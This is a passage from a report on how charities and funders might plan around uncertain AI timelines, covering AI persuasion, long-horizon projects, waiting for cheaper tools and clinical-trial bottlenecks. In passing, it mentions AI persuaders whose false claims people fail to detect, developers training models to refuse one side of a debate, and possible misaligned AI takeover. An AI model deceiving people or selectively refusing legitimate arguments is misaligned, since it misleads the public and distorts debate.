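When money limits how many conversations each side can have, making conversations cheaper magnifies the richer side's lead. Once both sides can afford to reach everyone who will listen, the richer side's extra money is useless and their efforts cancel out. A charity opposing a richer industry would prefer this to the original situation, so persuasion can change the result even when it cancels out. In practice, the industry could spend its extra money in other ways, such as advertising or lobbying.

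The effects may also fail to cancel for reasons other than money:

- **One side had few advocates before.** Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI could help small charities compete with rivals that can already afford professionals.
- **Developers favour one side.** A company could train its models to refuse to argue for some positions. This would give it influence over the result even if everyone had equal access to the models.
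- **One side has more people to win over.** Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. An unpopular cause has more opponents to convert, while a popular one has more supporters to lose.
- **Nobody is on the other side.** No lobby campaigns in favour of pandemics. A campaign for mask stockpiles would still have to compete with other demands on the budget, and charities that all used AI to raise money might mostly take donors from one another.

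Participants in the experiments were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. A campaign that invented its evidence could therefore do as well as an honest one until someone exposed the fabrication.

These causes also need more than a change in opinion. Many people who already dislike factory farming still buy its products because they are cheap and familiar. Pandemic defence is perhaps the most promising case, since few people oppose it in principle and a modest rise in public concern could protect its budget. Arms control is probably the least promising, because the decision is made by a few leaders and legislators whom a campaign's chatbots may never reach. A treaty also needs another government willing to sign it, and ratification in the United States requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present.

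## What to fund if a plateau is possible

Some people who try to do as much good as they can with their money have concluded that only work on AI is still worth funding. They expect transformative AI to arrive soon and make other long-horizon work pointless. Their argument has three versions:

- AI that does what people want will solve the other problems, so nobody needs to spend decades on malaria vaccines or laws against cages.
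- Misaligned AI will kill everyone or leave the world in an equally bad state, so the other problems will stop mattering.
- AI will change the world so much that today's plans will no longer make sense, so funders should save their money and plan again afterwards.

All three versions assume that transformative AI will arrive before the other work pays off. In the reference case it does not arrive before late 2041, and by then a vaccine that entered trials in 2027 could have been protecting people for several years. Frozen AI would leave most of the slow work to people. A takeover by misaligned AI would be less likely, but still possible. Funders who wait for things to settle down could wait fifteen years, and charities might lose the staff who know how to do the work.

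The argument has weaknesses even if AI keeps improving. Bednets wear out after about three years, so nearly all of their benefit comes early. If misaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, other work keeps about 90% of its expected value. Uncertainty also counts against AI projects, because a safety method designed for today's systems may not suit later ones. People have also misjudged new technologies before. In 1951, early in the nuclear age, Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under one government by the end of the century.

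*Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, an online discussion among effective altruists, applies the argument to deworming, which aims partly to raise children's earnings decades later. One participant expects AI to bring such rapid growth that programmes like this will matter much less. Another replies that this depends on when the gains reach the families in the programme, and that poor people waited a long time for the benefits of industrialisation. In a plateau, the gains would also be small. On the common assumption that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, an extra $100 would be worth about 15% less to these families if AI made them 17% richer, so deworming would still do most of the good it does now.

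A better argument for funding AI work is that it might do more good. A bednet grant could keep its full value and still achieve less than an equally large grant for AI safety. This could still be true in a plateau, since safety researchers could use the extra years well. But the case for AI work usually relies on a high chance that transformative AI will arrive soon, so it weakens as a plateau becomes more likely. A middle position is that AI reduces the expected value of other work by 50–90% rather than to zero. That could justify moving a lot of money into AI work, but the size of the reduction depends on how soon each project produces its benefits.

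### Projects that take years to pay off

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that people working on AI risk undervalue projects that need five years or more. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI within that time is about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he accepts that a five-year project might lose as much as half of its expected value, but thinks this would hardly matter if the project could achieve 10 or 100 times as much as a quick one.

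One of Ord's examples is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give away part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined. Growth that compounds for many years can bring very large returns, but Ord chose a successful organisation, and many new ones never grow like that. A funder should ask for evidence before accepting that a slow project is ten times better. Ord's rule of thumb is more moderate. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

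Later AI might also do the same work better. A comment on *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay about which strategy questions people can leave to future AI, argues that if there is a 50% chance that AI will soon do over 100 times as much work on a question, the value of working on it now roughly halves. At 90%, it falls tenfold. The authors reply that people should then design their work for the case in which this help doesn't come. A plateau is one such case, so it might require research that seems wasteful to someone who expects much better AI.

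The main argument against Ord's advice is that worlds in which AI arrives early deserve extra weight, because people are least prepared for them. The newsletter Multiplier gives the example of someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy that would make them 40% more effective in each later year. It starts from a forecast that 15% of the important decisions about AI will come before 2029 and 40% after 2036. On that forecast, the degree is worth taking. Multiplier then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third, leaving the years between unchanged. This raises the early share to 44% and lowers the late share to 13%, so starting work immediately becomes the better choice.

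Early arrival gets extra weight because few people are preparing for it, so each person can make more difference. They can also aim their work better, because they probably know which companies and politicians will be in charge. But the author took the weights from answers to a slightly different survey question and warns that they could be totally wrong.

The extra weight also suits people's time better than money. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that if AI arrived very soon, trained staff would be scarcer than money, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars at such short notice. For preventing an AI takeover, the note therefore favours researchers focusing on the early end of a two-to-ten-year range of arrival dates and funders on the later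 end. For making the future better if there is no takeover, it favours focusing on arrival dates more than ten years away.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney leans slightly towards early arrival, partly because people can switch from a short plan to a long one more easily than the reverse. The exception is work such as building a movement, which nobody can rush at the end.

These weights apply to work that prepares for AI. The number of lives a malaria vaccine saves doesn't depend on how many people are preparing for AI, so a health funder needs the weights only to compare the vaccine with AI preparation.

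Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. A plan for defending hospitals against AI-driven cyberattacks takes two years to write and is worth 100 units if transformative AI arrives within ten years and 40 if AI plateaus. A network of clinical trial sites takes ten years to build and is worth 10 units if transformative AI arrives within those ten years and 200 if AI plateaus. The table's third column triples the value of the cyberattack plan in the case where transformative AI arrives within ten years.

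| Chance of a plateau | Cyberattack plan | Cyberattack plan, with triple weight on early arrival | Trial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 274 | 29 |
| 20% | 88 | 248 | 48 |
| 40% | 76 | 196 | 86 |
| 60% | 64 | 144 | 124 |
| 80% | 52 | 92 | 162 |

The trial network is the better choice if the chance of a plateau is above 36%, or above 64% if the extra weight is applied. A funder who thinks the chance is 50% would therefore choose the trial network only without the extra weight, which nobody knows how to measure.

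The example allows only two outcomes, but AI could also improve slowly, and the network would still be useful if it was finished before transformative AI arrived. The funder should therefore use the chance that transformative AI takes more than ten years, which is higher than the chance of a plateau. Ord's median of 2038 puts the chance of a wait longer than ten years above half. On his forecast, the network is the better choice without the extra weight but may be the worse one with it.

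### Whether to wait for cheaper tools

A funder who has chosen a slow project may still wonder whether to start now or wait until AI makes it cheaper. Astronomers once faced a similar choice about computers. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take *N* months on today's computer, and the astronomers wait *s* months before buying a new one, then:

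time until the result = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, waiting to buy a computer brings the result forward only if the calculation would take more than 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26, months on a current one. Astronomers with a calculation that would take 41.2 months now would finish 3.25 months sooner by waiting a year and then buying a faster computer.

Most projects also include work that computers can't speed up. That work takes the same number of months whenever the project starts, so only the part that gets faster counts towards the threshold for waiting. If AI halved coding time every year, the threshold would be 12 ÷ ln 2, or about 17 months of coding. A project with six months of coding and five years of fieldwork should therefore start at once.

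*You should delay engineering-heavy research* suggests assuming such a yearly halving in AI safety research. Its author reviewed papers from 2024 and judged that half were mistimed. One, for example, relied on models that soon became outdated, and the paper would have taken less work to write in 2026. The author makes exceptions for work that finds security flaws, unblocks other researchers, teaches lasting skills or informs current policy debates. Ethan Mollick spent much of a decade building teaching games before ChatGPT transformed that work. In One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, he can think of at least two major projects he should have delayed.

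Falling costs can be a reason to wait even when speed is not. Suppose AI halves one part of a programme's cost every year, and that part starts at 30% of the total. The other 70% stays fixed. Suppose also that each year of delay loses 8% of the remaining benefit, because people go without help.

| Years of waiting | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per dollar, compared with starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
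| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 85% | 92% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 77.5% | 84.6% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 1.06 |
| 4 | 71.9% | 71.6% | 1.00 |

Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the cost by a larger percentage than it cuts the benefit. The first year cuts the cost by 15%, the second by a further 9% and the third by only 5%, so waiting is worthwhile for two years at most, and nearly all of the gain comes in the first.

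The yearly halving is an optimistic assumption for a plateau, because coding became cheaper largely because models improved. If that 30% of the cost fell by only a tenth each year, the total would fall by 3% in the first year, less than the 8% cost of delay. In that case, the programme should start immediately, so a funder who waits is betting that AI will keep improving.

Researchers can often start the slow part of a project now and leave the rest until later. Suppose they want to follow 5,000 people for five years to look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Collecting the data costs $7 million, and analysing it would cost $3 million at today's prices. If they start collecting now and the cost of analysis halves every year, the analysis will cost about $94,000 by the time they need it. If AI plateaus and the cost stays at $3 million, they will have lost nothing by starting early.

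Bednets offer no such saving. Planning and monitoring make up about a tenth of the cost in the earlier example, so halving them saves 5% in the first year, less than the assumed 8% loss from delay. The true loss is probably larger, because a net that arrives next year can't prevent a case of malaria this year.

Some donors are considering a much longer wait. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought argue that large donors who expect transformative AI should invest most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself, because their investments might grow 10- to 100-fold and AI workers could do jobs for which charities can't find enough people.

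*Contra MacAskill on saving money* reports that MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away about 5% of their philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, and recommends 30–50% instead. Other donors also own AI shares, so a rise in their price would not by itself increase one donor's proportion of all giving. New organisations also need time to learn their work and earn trust, however much money they have. MacAskill himself worries that this kind of learning could undermine the case for waiting.

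If AI plateaued, a donor who had waited for AI workers would not get them. The donor's investments might also lose value, because an AI winter could crash the valuations of leading AI companies, according to Forethought's note on timelines.

### Paying for the bottlenecks that AI exposes

When AI makes one step of a project cheaper, money often does more good at the next step. In the earlier tuberculosis example, each extra place at a clinic would have helped someone the software had already found. The same could be true of funding for clinical trials, delivery systems and drugs for people who can't pay much.

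Clinical trials are already short of capacity. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that they take over a third longer than a decade ago and that more than half of trial sites report capacity limits. ProMarket notes that trials and the failures within them account for most of the cost of a new drug.

More trial capacity could be valuable even if AI designed much better drugs. Teslo points out that trials show whether a drug works and also teach researchers about the disease and the compound, which helps them design the next drug. More trials would therefore supply some of the data that existing AI lacks.

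According to Asimov Press, critics of the campaign for faster trials fear that easier testing would expose more patients to harmful drugs, and would rather see companies develop better ones. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) gives them some support, reporting that AI-discovered drugs fail phase 2 trials about as often as others. A larger supply of mediocre candidates would mean more failed trials. A funder could avoid much of this problem by paying for better recruitment, data sharing and work to validate surrogate endpoints, which make trials more useful without lowering the standard for starting one.

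Economists would ask whether firms and governments will pay for all this anyway. They often will when a bottleneck is commercially attractive. Perrigo's *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (2026) describes Formation Bio, a start-up that uses AI to speed up trials, and Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* names Vial, a company with similar aims.

The OpenAI Foundation said in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year and had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Its job advertisement *Program Director, High-Burden Diseases* lists Alzheimer's and public health data among its first priorities. According to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation's New Alzheimer's Effort*, the foundation's publicity for its Alzheimer's programme prominently features funding for clinical trials. A small donor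 who gives to the same trials may therefore add little.

The value of a grant depends heavily on when someone else would have paid. If a network of trial sites brings benefits for ten years, and a company would have built it two years later, the donor has bought two years of benefits. If nobody else would have built it, the donor has bought all ten, and the same grant is worth five times as much. (The company could also spend its money on something else useful, which would narrow the difference.)

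Firms have the least reason to fund work whose benefits they can't charge for. A company that spends years validating a surrogate endpoint helps its rivals as much as itself. Donors and governments could promise to buy new antibiotics and tuberculosis vaccines if they work, since these products may not otherwise earn back their cost.

Changing the rules for trials may be even cheaper. Century of Bio describes Teslo's view that policy can probably achieve more than technology. She already has a fellowship from Renaissance Philanthropy, so even this area has some funding.

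Governments in the poorest countries can't easily fill the gap. *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions*, a 2026 post from the think tank Center for Global Development, says that governments of low-income countries spend about $17 per person on health each year, while an essential package of care would cost about $79. The post projects that the AI boom will bring $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropy and proposes two uses for some of it.

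One option is a $50 million annual programme to help about 30 countries decide which treatments to fund. India's agency for this work returned $9 for each dollar spent, and could have returned $71 if the government had fully carried out its advice. If half of the countries fail and the other 15 each spend $2 million a year with returns in that range, those 15 would gain between $270 million and $2.1 billion a year. AI could help with the analysis, since India managed only 30 assessments in four years. But the difference between $9 and $71 comes from advice the government did not carry out, and AI can't make those decisions for governments.

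The other proposal is to give $2.5 billion a year directly to the health budgets of six to ten poor countries. At $200 for each year of healthy life, that would save about 12.5 million healthy years annually. The post's author concedes that expanding bednet programmes would save more healthy years per dollar, but argues that stronger health systems would keep producing benefits after the donors leave. He has managed the international network that the first proposal would expand, so a funder should look for an independent estimate.

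Much of the new philanthropic money depends on the value of AI companies. If a plateau caused their shares to fall, other donors might cut their planned giving just as trials and clinics were becoming more important. So the objection that somebody else will pay is weaker in a plateau than it appears during the boom.

### Choices that hold up and choices that are bets

Some grants make sense whether or not AI stalls. Others do well in only one of those cases, and a funder should make them only if the potential benefit is large enough to justify the risk.

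| Choice | Does it hold up? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets and other help that works within about three years | Yes | Most of the benefit comes before AI could change much |
| Collecting good health and scientific data | Yes | Existing models need it, and better ones could use it too |
| More trial capacity and better trial rules | Mostly | A plateau leaves trials slow, and better AI would supply more drugs to test |
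| Masks, air filters and spare vaccine factories | Yes | They protect against natural outbreaks and AI-assisted attacks |
| Legal limits on crowding farm animals | Mostly | AI could make crowded farms more profitable in either case |
| Twenty years of research on a question that better AI could answer | Bet on a plateau | Transformative AI could make most of the work unnecessary |
| Expensive software built closely around 2026 models | Bet on a plateau | Better models could soon replace it |
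| Funding only work that pays off within two years | Bet on early arrival | It rules out vaccines, new organisations and most legal reform |
| Keeping most of a fortune in AI shares until AI can do the charities' work | Bet on early arrival | In a plateau the shares may fall and the AI workers never come |

Betting on one arrival date for transformative AI can still be the right choice. In the interview, Ord warns people not to avoid long projects merely because they would feel foolish if AI made years of work obsolete. He also thinks each person should specialise, as long as somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date. A tuberculosis charity doesn't need its own plan for transformative AI in 2029, but a foundation that funds many charities should check that they are not all relying on the same date.

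A funder can also pay for a long-term project in stages. The first grant for a new research institute might cover two years of planning, recruitment and data collection, and leave the expensive building for a second grant. Before paying for the building, the funder could check whether new AI models still score low on fresh tests and how much of the institute's work existing models can do. If AI has advanced so far that the institute no longer makes sense, the funder keeps most of its money, and other researchers can still use the data.
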